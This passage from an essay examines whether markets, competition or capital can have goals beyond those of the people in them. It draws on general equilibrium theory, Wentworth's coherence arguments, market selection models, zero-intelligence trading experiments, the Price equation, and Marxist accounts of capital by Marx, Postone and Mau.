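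A system that aimed to maximise a weighted sum of utilities would presumably return to the maximum after a disturbance. Whether a market does so depends on people's tastes and possessions, and the theorem shows that assuming people are rational isn't enough to tell whether it will. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, also observes that economists have no adequate account of how prices adjust in a competitive market. If every buyer and seller takes prices as given, nobody in the model can change them.

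Still, the theorem shows only that markets could move away from equilibrium, not that real bread markets do. The bakers' city is an ordinary case where supply recovers. The theorem also holds each person's possessions fixed and lets only prices vary, so it doesn't rule out tests that also use data on who owns what. Many economists concluded that general equilibrium theory made no testable predictions, since aggregate demand could be almost anything. Chiappori and Ekeland call this claim somewhat excessive and say that later work has drastically reconsidered it.

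### The representative individual

Macroeconomists have often avoided these difficulties by assuming that all consumers together behave like one "representative" individual. Under that assumption, the economy has a stable equilibrium and maximises that individual's utility.

The assumption holds only in special circumstances. For total spending on each good to depend only on total income, moving a euro from one person to another must not change what the two of them buy altogether. Everybody, rich or poor, would have to spend an extra euro in the same way. Chiappori and Ekeland trace a version of this condition to Giovanni Antonelli in 1886. Surveys of household spending strongly contradict the condition. One can relax it, for instance by supposing that each person always gets the same share of total income, but then one has to explain why incomes would follow that pattern.

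Kirman thought that the representative individual deserved "a decent burial". He complained that such an individual has nobody to trade with, so models of a market economy often contain no trade. He also complained that the individual who represents an economy today may not represent it after a change in policy. Limits on borrowing to buy shares, for example, affect only some investors. One can still find an individual whose choices match the total afterwards, but that individual will have different preferences. The supposed goal therefore changes with circumstances, as the cement makers' as-if objective does.

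Kirman gives an example from the economist Michael Jerison in which two people receive fixed shares of total income. Their combined purchases match those that a single "representative individual" would make with the total income. Yet both people prefer situation A to situation B, while the representative individual prefers B to A.

To see how this can happen, suppose there is a third situation, C. The first person ranks C above A and A above B, and the other ranks A above B and B above C. Economists infer the representative's preferences from the pair's total purchases. If the pair could have afforded their total purchases in A at the prices of C, but bought something else, the economist records a preference for C over A. This requires only that at least one of them prefers C to A, as the first person does. The economist may likewise record a preference for B over C, which the other person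 holds. The representative then ranks B above C and C above A, and therefore B above A, even though both people prefer A to B.

This example does not support the view that capitalism has ends that no human shares, because the representative's preferences do not cause anything in it. The two people buy what they like at the prices they face, and the representative is an economist's summary of the totals. The example shows that the summary is a bad guide to what people want, but it gives no reason to think that something else in the economy wants B.

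Jackson and Yariv looked for a stricter kind of representative, one with the same type of preferences as the people it represents. They asked when people's average utility could equal the representative's utility from average consumption. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of what they consume. If two people consume 50 each, their average utility is about 7.1. If one consumes nothing and the other 100, it is 5. Average consumption is 50 in both cases, so no function of average consumption can equal both values. Jackson and Yariv proved that such a representative exists only if utility is linear, which means that another euro is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. Economists' standard models almost never assume this.

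A group can behave unlike any of its members even when they share the same reward and differ only in their attitudes to risk. Economists measure those attitudes with a number called relative risk aversion, and often assume that each person's number is the same whatever the stakes. Suppose two people have values of 0.2 and 0.8, and their group maximises the average of their utilities. By Jackson and Yariv's formula, the group's value is 0.5 when the reward is $1 but about 0.21 when it is $1,000. The group becomes bolder as the stakes rise, although each member's attitude to risk is constant.

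The group in this last example does have a utility function, but of a different type from its members'. Jackson and Yariv's theorem counts against economists who assume that the two types must match, but it therefore does not prove that groups maximise nothing. The theorem also affects some of the figures above. Pellegrino, for instance, models customers as a single representative consumer, so his estimate of their gains cannot show how those gains were shared or what they were worth to different people.

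### Can anyone exploit a market?

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, reached the question by another route. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth recalled combining two ideas. According to the efficient market hypothesis, it is extremely hard to extract free money from financial markets. According to a family of results called coherence theorems, a system that trades and yields no free money must be maximising expected utility. Together these seemed to imply that a financial market has a utility function, and Wentworth wanted to know what it was.

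An example of someone who breaks the rule shows the reasoning behind the theorems. A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny each time to swap his drink for one he prefers. After three swaps he has the drink he started with and three pence less. This can't happen to someone whose choices follow a utility function, because each swap would have to raise his utility, and the original drink can't have a higher utility than itself.

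In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued that a market can avoid such losses without a utility function. He imagined a committee that changes its pizza only by unanimous agreement. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Whichever of the two pizzas they have, they won't swap it for the other. The committee never trades in a cycle, so nobody can take all its money through repeated swaps. But it doesn't rank one pizza above the other, and it isn't indifferent either, since an indifferent committee would swap whenever it cost nothing.

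Wentworth thought that a market resembles this committee because prices do not reveal how wealth is distributed among the traders. Suppose Olga always keeps her money in shares and Carl always keeps his in bonds. Each starts with €100, and they bet €50 on an election. Share and bond prices depend on the rest of the world and are the same whoever wins. But if Olga wins the bet, together they want €150 of shares and €50 of bonds, and if Carl wins, they want the reverse. The market's combined demand therefore depends on its history. The market also has no preference between the two histories, because the winner will not agree to give the money back.

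Economists say a market of this kind has no representative agent, but they may not have proved as much as Wentworth needed. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* reported that a search of the economics literature found no general proof that markets lack a utility function. The closest result ruled out only functions of one restricted form.

Wentworth later changed his mind. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, had argued that the traders could sign contracts with one another, and published an account of his conversation with Wentworth as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. In *Why Not Subagents?* (June 2023), Wentworth set out the argument with a new pizza example. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy, and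 David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni. They may therefore be stuck with mushroom, even though those two trades together would get them pepperoni.

Before any offers arrive, they can agree that John will sometimes accept anchovy in place of mushroom and that David will sometimes accept pepperoni in place of anchovy. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Suppose that without the contract they would get mushroom 40 per cent of the time, and anchovy and pepperoni 30 per cent each. With it, they might get mushroom 30 per cent, anchovy 30 and pepperoni 40, which leaves both better off. Whenever preferences have a gap of this kind, a similar contract can make everyone better off, and once the gaps are gone, the group's choices follow a single utility function.

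*Why Not Subagents?* therefore challenges economists with the claim that if a market has no utility function, its traders are missing out on gains, and somebody could get rich by arranging the contracts that would capture them. The suggested alternative title was "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences", and the conclusion is close to Negishi's. If people with the same beliefs could insure one another against every event from the start, the weights in his sum would never have to change, and the economy would act like one consistent maximiser.

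There are good reasons why nobody has collected this money. A worker who had insured all her future wages would have little reason to go on working, so no company will sell her the policy. People who are not yet born cannot sign contracts. *Why Not Subagents?* presents the argument as a sketch and assumes that the traders agree about which offers are likely to come, but Olga and Carl presumably bet because they disagreed about the election. The essay suggests that bets and insurance might repair the argument in such cases, but does not show how.

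If the argument succeeded, it would show that traders have reasons to make their joint behaviour consistent. The resulting utility function would come from their bargain, as a company's policy can come from bargaining among its directors. It would last only until someone joined the market without signing the contract, and new people join financial markets every day.

### An outcome that does not exist beforehand

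All these results assume that people's preferences are already complete. The cement makers face a fixed demand curve, and Anna and Ben know before they meet how they value bread and wine. The economist James Buchanan rejected this assumption in 1982. His *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* responded to an essay by Norman Barry, who had written that the patterns of a market appear to come from an all-knowing mind. Economists often say that such a mind could dictate the result that the market produces if it knew everybody's utility function.

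Buchanan replied that the functions cannot be known in advance because they do not yet exist. People face real choices, and they do not know what they will choose until they enter the market and trade. Afterwards an economist can describe their choices as maximising some "as if" function, but the choices themselves generated that function. The market's outcome therefore has no existence apart from the process of voluntary exchange that produces it. On this view, the market is not a means even to efficiency, and Buchanan wanted economists to purge their theory of the idea that it is.

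Buchanan's objection is more radical than Hayek's. Hayek denied that a market has a single ranking of ends, but he could still allow that each person in it has one. If Buchanan is right, the individual rankings are incomplete too, so there is nothing definite for a market to maximise until the trading is over. A goal that can be stated only after the trading can't help us predict the outcome.

People can choose freely and still be predictable, so Buchanan probably overstated the case when he held that no designer could know people's choices in advance unless they lacked free will. Mrs Gardner was free not to ask for the wine, and a baker who has watched her customers for years can guess fairly well how many loaves they will buy on Saturday. For familiar goods, a demand curve can describe what people would do before they do it. An economist who knows the cement makers' costs and their customers'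 habits can use *F* to forecast what will happen if a third firm opens next year.

The objection has more force when a product is new. Few people had a settled view of how much they would give up to own a smartphone before they had seen one. They formed their views by trying the phones, watching their friends and comparing prices. An economist could later have written down an as-if objective for that market, but it would have described preferences that companies and customers created as the market developed.

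## Can competition give the system a goal that nobody in it holds?

A company that keeps losing money usually closes, whatever its managers were trying to do. If unprofitable companies close and profitable ones expand, the businesses in an economy may come to look as though they all sought profit, even if few did. Economists call this process market selection. Unlike an as-if objective, market selection gives people who think the whole economy has a goal a mechanism that changes which firms exist.

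### Survivors without a plan

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that managers can't simply choose the most profitable project, because they rarely know what a project will earn. One project may have a higher average return and another a smaller risk of ruin, and either might turn out to earn more. Afterwards, though, anyone can see which firms made money. Those firms stay in business and the others disappear, whatever the reasoning behind their decisions.

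In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the petrol then moves to another road, some drivers stranded there can set off again. The pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed course, and an economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the change.

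The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully tells a researcher that she has not adjusted her workforce. Firms that already used more machinery and fewer workers now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine.

In this account, a firm can survive without making the largest possible profit, because it only has to do better than its actual rivals, who may all be lazy or stupid. It may also just be lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is level with the other again. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players left the game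 to their heirs. Surviving for a hundred years is therefore weak evidence that a company is well managed, unless we know how many companies started out with it.

In 1953, Milton Friedman went further than Alchian, arguing that a business prospers when its behaviour happens to match "rational and informed maximization of returns", and otherwise loses resources and needs outside help to survive (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, 2002). He thought this helped to justify treating firms as if they maximised profit. Alchian's argument supports only the weaker claim that survivors make some profit, yet *One analogy can hide another* (2009) reports that both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation now claim his article as their own.

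Neither argument shows that the economy has a goal. Alchian observed that plants grow on the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster, not because the plants want to be there. The Chicago traffic does resemble a goal-seeking system, because it can still get through by another route when the first is blocked. But this happens only if some drivers are already on the other route. If nobody is, all the traffic stops, whereas Romeo would start looking for a way over the wall.

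Selection also does not resist changes in the conditions for survival. If a government began to cover the losses of every firm with more than 500 employees, large loss-making firms would survive and smaller ones would still fail. Competition would then favour size, and selection would do nothing to make survival depend on profit again. Shareholders or taxpayers might object, but they would be acting on their own goals.

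Alchian thought that real managers, unlike the drivers, copy successful rivals' mark-ups, accounting ratios and advertising policies, and sometimes invent something by copying badly. He regarded imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, and innovation as the counterpart of mutation. Both make an economy much more flexible, because people can look for and find routes that nobody was already on. But those people are trying to make money, so this flexibility is not evidence of a further goal beyond theirs.

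### Traders who bid at random

Researchers can use a laboratory market to test how much a market's performance depends on the traders' aims. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls teaching a course on computer trading at Carnegie Mellon University after the 1987 stock market crash. His students wrote programs that traded with one another, and they asked him to enter one too. He and Dan Gode wrote a one-line strategy, then filled a market with twelve copies of it, six buyers and six sellers.

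Each seller had a private cost for each unit, and each buyer a private value. Sellers asked for a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers bid a random amount between zero and their value. A sale took place whenever a bid met an ask, which economists call a double auction. The programs had no memory, didn't learn and didn't try to get a good price, but these limits on asks and bids kept them from trading at a loss.

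Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared these programs with human traders and with programs that bid at random without the no-loss limit. Efficiency here means the percentage of the greatest possible total surplus that the traders obtained. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the averages for their five markets, which had different patterns of supply and demand:

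| Market | Random, no limit | Random, no losses | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

The random traders with the no-loss limit did about as well as people in four markets and better in the fifth. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this. They found many, but none that changed the result.

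Probability is part of the explanation. If the lowest ask is €45 and each buyer bids at random up to the value they place on the good, a buyer who values it at €90 will bid enough half the time, while one who values it at €50 will do so only one time in ten. The buyers who value the good most therefore tend to get it first. Sellers with the lowest costs likewise tend to sell first, so the traders realise most of the surplus without any of them trying to.

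This doesn't work equally well in every market. Sunder describes a simple model in which one buyer and one seller ought to trade and the others ought not to, and expected efficiency can fall to about 80 per cent. According to *Time Matters* (2021), the computer scientist Dave Cliff showed that random traders fall short of human efficiency in some lopsided markets, such as those where every seller has the same cost. Cliff then gave them a simple rule for adjusting their profit margins after each bid or sale, and they behaved much more like people. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the original results but found that they depended on an assumption about the market's rules that nobody had noticed.

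High total surplus can also hide large differences in who gets it. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) points out that Gode and Sunder themselves noted that individual traders' profits were further from the theoretical prediction in the random markets than in the human ones.

Gode and Sunder had reported that prices in markets with random traders converged towards equilibrium during each trading day. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat found that these prices fluctuated widely instead, with a typical standard deviation of 8.53, compared with 1.70 among human traders.

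Their other criticism concerns the no-loss limit, which Gode and Sunder had called a budget constraint imposed by the market. The limit stops a buyer from paying more than the good is worth to her, whereas a budget stops her only from spending money she doesn't have. No auctioneer could enforce the limit without knowing her private valuation. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the limit is a modest form of self-interest that the programmers gave the traders. They seem to be right, and the limit matters, since removing it halved efficiency in the fourth market, as the table shows.

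The experiment still shows that traders with no aim beyond avoiding losses can produce a nearly efficient outcome. Sunder concludes that "a certain kind of intelligence" appears to lie in the rules and structure of markets. The e/acc movement might welcome that phrase, but he identifies the intelligence with extracting surplus, which is neither profit nor growth. And if random bids under suitable rules can produce efficiency, a market's efficiency gives us little reason to think it has a goal.

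### How fast can selection change an economy?

Gode and Sunder's traders never went bankrupt or expanded, so their experiment did not involve selection. Biologists often use an equation devised by the population geneticist George Price to work out what selection can do. The equation applies to firms as well as to animals.

Let *z* be a firm's value for some trait, and *w* the factor by which its capital grows in a year, so that *w* = 1.06 means growth of 6 per cent. Let Δ*z* be the change in the firm's trait over the year. If each firm counts in proportion to its capital, and a bar marks an average, then

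Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

The first term, the covariance, measures selection. It is positive if firms with more of the trait grow faster, and zero if the trait makes no difference to growth. The second term measures imperfect inheritance, which here means firms' failure to keep the trait from one year to the next. E is an average across all capital.

Suppose profit-seeking firms hold half of an economy's capital and grow by 6 per cent a year, while other firms grow by 4 per cent. If *z* is 1 for a profit-seeking firm and 0 for any other, *z̄* is the profit-seekers' share of capital. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005 and the average growth factor is 1.05, so selection raises the share by about 0.48 percentage points in the first year. If no firm changes its aims, the share reaches about 55 per cent in 10 years and 72 per cent in 50.

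Suppose that 2 per cent of the profit-seekers' capital passes each year to firms with other aims, perhaps because a founder leaves the business to a charitable foundation or new managers care more about the company's size than its earnings. In the first year the second term is −0.5 × 1.06 × 0.02/1.05, or about −1.01 percentage points. This outweighs the gain from selection, so the profit-seekers' share falls to 49.5 per cent. It falls to about 45 per cent after 10 years and 32 per cent after 50, even though profit-seeking firms grow faster throughout.

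The outcome depends on how the drift compares with the difference in growth. With a drift of 0.5 per cent a year, the profit-seekers' share would settle at 73.5 per cent. If the drift exceeds about 1.9 per cent, their share eventually falls to almost nothing. Capital can also drift towards profit-seekers, as in the hostile takeovers that Hart and Zingales described, and their share then rises faster than it would through selection alone. Whether competition makes an economy profit-seeking therefore depends on both the drift and the difference in growth, so an argument based only on the survival of the profitable is incomplete.

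### Fisher's theorem and the case for acceleration

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* draws on a biological result that Ronald Fisher published in 1930. As the notes state it, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. The notes apply this to "any collection of organisms", including companies and states, and argue that regulation therefore slows progress by suppressing variation.

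If the trait in the Price equation is growth itself, the first term is the covariance of growth with itself, which is its variance. In the example, the variance is 0.0001, so selection raises average growth from 5 per cent to about 5.01 per cent in the first year. The whole increase comes from the profit-seekers' greater share of capital.

Fisher's theorem covers only this contribution from selection, and it counts only variation that organisms inherit. Suppose the firms that grew by 6 per cent were merely lucky, and every firm can expect 5 per cent next year. This year's variance is the same as before, but the second term of the Price equation now exactly cancels the first, so average growth does not rise. Greater variety among firms has the benefit claimed in the notes only if the differences in growth last.

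Average growth can also fall while selection pushes it up. If growth depends on profit, the kind of crowding that wiped out profits in the cake market can easily outweigh a gain of a hundredth of a percentage point from selection. The theorem does not cover such changes in conditions.

Fitness can also differ from what is good for civilisation. The notes hold that resources typically flow to companies that are useful to civilisation, but selection depends on how fast a company grows compared with others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave the example of a gene that saves a whole species from extinction. The gene doesn't become more common as a result, because animals without it benefit just as much. Similarly, a chemical company that publishes a way to prevent explosions may save many lives without outgrowing its rivals, because they can all use the same method.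 Another company may outgrow its rivals by dumping its waste in a river.

### Do companies evolve?

The example of the gene comes from *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007), which argues that companies do not evolve the way living things do. Companies compete, sometimes die, and occasionally produce offspring as spin-offs. But a spin-off may have little in common with its parent, since much of a company's character comes from its senior people, and a chief executive cannot be copied. If the resemblance fades after four generations, selection can accumulate over only those four.

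DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. This accuracy lets a gene with a 3 per cent advantage spread over 768 generations, after which another gene that depends on it can start to spread. Yudkowsky estimates that companies would have had time for at most ten generations, even if they copied themselves perfectly. Bankruptcy removes incompetent companies, but Yudkowsky compares this to how long-lived stars are more likely to be in the sky when we look up, even though they don't make other stars burn for longer.

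Yudkowsky expressed the difference in bits, the unit of information Dennett used for his picture of dots. If half the companies in a group fail, learning that a particular one survived provides one bit. Specifying a complicated feature, such as the way a car maker coordinates its suppliers, may take hundreds. On this view, people supply nearly all of the design, and selection by bankruptcy adds only a few bits.

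This is a strong argument against the idea that selection designs companies, but a much weaker one against selection for a simple trait. The profit-seeking firms in the example above had no offspring. They grew while keeping the same aim, and that was enough to change the economy's average. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly argued that a single step of selection among self-copying machines could have dramatic results if one machine lost its off switch.

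However, this process can be very slow among companies. If one of a thousand equally sized firms grew by 6 per cent a year and the others by 4 per cent, it would need about 363 years to acquire half of all capital. Few companies have kept the same policy for that long.

Another commenter replied that companies can copy one another's ideas without reproducing. This is Alchian's mechanism, which can work much faster than bankruptcy but is sometimes slow. A third commenter pointed out that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, even though its advocates had been promoting it since the 1930s. Managers usually copy a successful rival because they want similar success. So the more an economy changes through imitation, the harder it is to argue that what people in it want has no influence on its direction.

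### What competition rewards

Friedman's argument also assumes that firms that maximise profit are the most likely to survive. Blume and Easley tested this in a model where firms can expand only by reinvesting their earnings. In the model, a firm that maximises profit drives out one that doesn't if their owners are equally patient and the first firm consistently earns a sufficiently higher return.

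However, patience can matter more than profit. Suppose one owner earns 5 per cent a year and values satisfaction next year at 97 per cent of satisfaction now, while a less patient owner earns 8 per cent but values next year's satisfaction at only 92 per cent. The long-run outcome in the model depends on the return multiplied by the value placed on next year's satisfaction, which is about 1.02 for the patient owner (1.05 × 0.97) and 0.99 for the other (1.08 × 0.92). If these returns persist, the less profitable firm wins in the long run because its owner spends less and reinvests more, so competition here favours accumulation more directly than profit.

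Even when only profit maximisers remain, the economy may not settle down. As the firms that use one technology expand, the prices of what they buy and sell change, and firms with another technology may become more profitable. Blume and Easley give examples in which these shifts continue forever, in cycles or in chaotic patterns. In one, the economy produces less than it could with its resources. The survival of profit maximisers therefore doesn't guarantee the efficient outcome that economists usually associate with them.

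Something similar happened among trading programs. In 1990 researchers held a tournament in Santa Fe for thirty of them. The winning program, entered by Todd Kaplan, stayed out of the bidding until a buyer and a seller had almost agreed on a price, and then took the deal. When researchers later let the more profitable strategies multiply, Kaplan's did well against a mixed field but badly once most traders used it, presumably because too few were left to do the negotiating. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* describes the population as going through ups and downs instead of improving steadily. Selection rewarded profit at each stage, and the market as a whole sometimes worked less well as a result.

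Investors do not necessarily correct such problems. In Blume and Easley's model, if all investors forecast correctly, they never fund firms that fail to maximise profit, so selection has no such firms to remove. If investors disagree and cannot insure against every event, those with mistaken beliefs may grow richer and keep financing inefficient firms. A market therefore does not reliably transfer wealth to the people with the most accurate beliefs.

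Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached a result even more awkward for Friedman. In their model, a firm's earnings vary by chance, and it fails if it runs out of capital. Money kept in the firm protects it against losses, but the owners would rather have that money now unless it earns enough in the firm. Since each extra euro of capital adds less to earnings than the last, a profit-maximising firm holds capital up to a certain level and pays out everything above it, so a run of losses will eventually wipe that capital out.

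A simpler case shows why failure is certain. Suppose a firm gains €1 million in a good year and loses €1 million in a bad one, and 60 per cent of years are good. It pays out any reserves above €5 million. Five bad years in a row will ruin it, and the chance of that in any given five years is about 1 per cent. Over an unlimited time, such a run is certain to happen. A firm that also starts with €5 million but pays a steady dividend of only €100,000 a year, half its average earnings, has a better than 60 per cent chance of lasting forever, because its reserves tend to grow.

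Dutta and Radner prove that, if new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, almost none of the firms that survive for a very long time will have been maximising profit, even if new profit maximisers keep arriving. But this result concerns the very long run. The firm that holds €5 million would last about 74 years on average, which is long enough to matter to an economy. They also leave out takeovers, and acknowledge that a bidder who wanted a cautious firm's reserves might change the outcome.

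Evidence from several industries suggests that a factory's survival depends on more than its efficiency. Researchers have often measured a factory's productivity by its sales revenue because they did not know its prices. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe both prices and quantities. Factories that produced more from the same inputs tended to charge less, so revenue made them look less efficient than they were. After separating prices from quantities, Foster and colleagues found that efficiency and demand each affected survival more than earlier studies had suggested.

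For example, one brickworks might make 100 pallets per worker and sell them at €8 each, while another makes 90 and sells them at €10. The first is more efficient, but it takes in €800 per worker, while the second takes in €900. If the second can charge more only because it has no competitor nearby, it may outlast the first without being better at making bricks.

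## Is accumulation the aim of capital itself?

Selection can at most make profit-seeking firms more common. Karl Marx made the bolder claim that growth belongs to the nature of capital. *The General Formula for Capital*, a chapter of his book *Capital* (1867), begins with two ways of using money.

### A circuit with no stopping point

A peasant sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money. Marx writes this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. The peasant wanted clothes, so the sequence ends once he has them. A merchant starts with money, buying 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and reselling it for £110. Marx writes this as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increase. He calls the extra £10 surplus-value, and says money becomes capital by going through this movement.

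The peasant who sells corn to buy clothes makes a sensible exchange even if the two are worth exactly the same, because he needs something to wear. The merchant starts and finishes with money, and one sum of money differs from another only in size, so his deal makes sense only if the sum grows. A miser who kept £100 at home would end up with as much as a merchant who turned £100 into £100, and would run fewer risks.

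For the same reason, the circuit has no natural end, whereas the peasant's exchange ends when he gets his coat. The merchant's £110 is a limited sum, just as the £100 was, and whatever reason he had for enlarging the £100 applies equally to the £110. If he spends the money or locks it away, it stops being capital. If he makes 10 per cent on every round and reinvests everything, he has £121 after two rounds, about £259 after ten and £1,083 after twenty-five, and he has the same reason to continue each time.

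However, the lack of a stopping point is not a reason to continue. Marx argues only that a merchant who is already aiming at expansion has the same inducement to enlarge £110 as £100. A merchant who wants a £500 house can leave the cotton trade when he has £500.

In the London Review of Books, the social theorist Jon Elster accused Marx of trying to deduce capital from the mere existence of money, by arguing that money is inherently expansionary and can preserve itself only by multiplying. Marx skipped the question of why early capitalists started to reinvest, to which Max Weber later devoted vast empirical studies.

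### The merchant and his role

Marx distinguished the circuit from the person who carries it out. The expansion of value is the "objective basis or main-spring" of the circuit, and it becomes that person's "subjective aim". By Marx's definition, people act as capitalists only in so far as their sole motive is to get ever richer. He describes such a person as capital "endowed with consciousness and a will", but the consciousness and will belong to the person.

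One can compare the objective basis to the object of a game. The object of chess is checkmate, whatever the players want. A father who is letting his daughter win has another aim, and his moves make sense only in light of it. Similarly, the object of M–C–M′ is a larger sum of money, though a particular merchant may trade because he likes travelling or fears idleness. On this reading, capital does not itself aim at accumulation, just as chess does not itself aim at checkmate. The "aim" of capital is the standard of success for a certain role, and only the people who take on that role want anything.

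Other passages in the chapter go further. Marx calls value "the active factor" in the process that turns the merchant's money into cotton and back, and he describes its expansion as automatic. In the 1887 English translation, value "assumes an automatically active character". Ben Fowkes's 1976 translation has "automatic subject" instead, which is closer to Marx's German, *automatisches Subjekt*. "Subject" is the stronger term, since even a clock is automatically active, whereas a subject in the tradition Marx inherited from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel acts and develops itself.

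Marx's tone makes it hard to know how literally to take this. He says that value has acquired an "occult quality" of adding to itself and that it lays golden eggs, which sounds like mockery. He also calls M–C–M′ the formula of capital as it first appears in buying and selling. Later in the book he looks for the source of the increase and finds it in work. *How To Make No Sense of Marx* (Mandel, 1989) gives the standard illustration. A worker who replaces the value of her wages in four hours but works for eight spends half the day working unpaid for her employer, much as a serf worked three days a week on his lord's land.

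Elster rejects the labour theory of value, on which this account of profit depends. But even if Marx was right about profit, money grows only because people work for the person who advanced it, so its growth is less automatic than Marx's image of golden eggs suggests.

### Capital as the subject

The historian and social theorist Moishe Postone took seriously the idea of capital as an automatic subject. Nesbitt, in *From the Moving Contradiction to the Automatic Subject*, ranks Postone's *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993) among the most important twentieth-century studies of *Capital*. In a passage from the book reproduced by Autonomies (2018), Postone calls for the abolition of "the self-grounding, self-moving Subject (capital)". Only then, he argues, could people take charge of the social practices that they themselves carry on.

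Postone meant that people who work for one another through buying and selling create a structure that then controls all of them, not that capital has a hidden mind. In this view, the rule of employers over workers is secondary, because employers are under the same pressure. A mill owner who would prefer to run her looms more slowly still has to keep up with other mills.

Jackson, in *Lebowitz, Lukács and Postone*, reports the common objection that this view leaves no room for workers to change anything. Marx described how a workers' movement and factory inspectors together brought about legal limits on factory hours. Postone, by contrast, treated workers' struggles as part of the relation between capital and labour, not as a challenge to it. The economist Michael Lebowitz answers that workers have their own circuit, C–M–C, in which they sell their labour to buy what they need, and that capital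 never entirely controls those needs.

The limit on hours also offers a test of Postone's claim that capital itself aims at expansion. Marx argued later in *Capital* that when the law blocked a longer working day, employers responded by speeding up machinery and getting more work out of each hour. Finding another route to expansion is what we would expect if capital had that aim, but a mill owner who had lost two hours' output a day also had her own reason to buy faster machines. To justify talk of a further aim, Postone would have to show that assuming one gives better predictions than the owners' aims alone.

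Postone did little to meet this kind of demand. The review *Moishe Postone's Time, labour and social domination* criticizes him for never applying his theory to facts. The theory is meant to explain the Soviet Union, for example, but Postone offered no concrete analysis of it.

### Compulsion without a commander

In *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations* (2021), the philosopher Søren Mau explains the same pressure without relying on a single subject. He distinguishes three kinds of power. Violence works through pain and the fear of death, ideology works through people's beliefs, and economic power works by changing people's surroundings so that they have to behave in a certain way to make a living.

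A slave works because somebody forces him to, whereas a free worker has to find an employer herself. She has no land or machinery of her own with which to support herself. She can leave any particular employer, but she then has to find another. Mandel similarly argues that a few people can drop out and live on wild berries, but there are not enough berries for 50 million American families.

Employers also put pressure on one another. If one mill cuts its costs, the others must match it or lose customers, whatever their owners prefer. Mau treats this pressure and workers' dependence as distinct sources of capital's power, and thinks Postone was wrong to treat workers' dependence as a by-product of something deeper. William Westgard-Cruice found this correction compelling in his 2023 review of Mau's book *Mute Compulsion* in the geography journal *Antipode*.

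According to Mau's book, people under economic power face "an emergent property of social relations" rather than another person. An emergent property is a feature of a whole that its parts lack. A traffic jam, for example, is a property of many cars together, and it can delay drivers without having a goal. Mau's theory explains how capital can constrain people, which likewise doesn't require capital to have a goal. Mau does write of capital reorganising production "to achieve its aims", but a description of what competing employers do could replace this phrase without weakening the explanation.

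Mau argues that the power of capital is "partly the result of its own exercise". Because workers need wages, employers can decide how they work. Because employers compete, they divide the work into small operations and install machinery to match. A worker who has spent ten years on one operation then can't make the whole product alone, so she needs an employer even more than before. Supply chains extend this dependence across borders. The people of a town could take over the local car plant, but they would still need parts from a dozen countries.

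A circle of this kind keeps a pattern going, but a goal requires more, such as a way to correct departures from it. Marx described a negative feedback that may do this, and it is probably the closest thing in Marxist theory to a thermostat. When wages rise far enough to hurt profits, employers replace workers with machines or stop hiring. Unemployment then rises, the people who still have jobs become easier to replace, wages fall and profits recover.

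This loop has the same weakness as the example of the lake that always returns to its usual level. Each employer watches her own accounts, and nothing measures profitability across the economy and corrects it. The loop can also fail, since wages may stay high for years if unions are strong or unemployment benefits are generous.

Mau goes further and treats economic crises as part of capital's power rather than breakdowns of it, because they let firms cut wages and make people work harder. This risks making the theory impossible to refute, because a boom can be taken as evidence that capital is growing and a slump as evidence that it is disciplining workers. The theory would then have the same problem as the claims about Dennett's lectern. Mau could avoid this by predicting which slumps will restore profits. For instance, Mau might predict that profits will recover sooner in countries that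 give people who lose their jobs little support.

### Growth for its own sake

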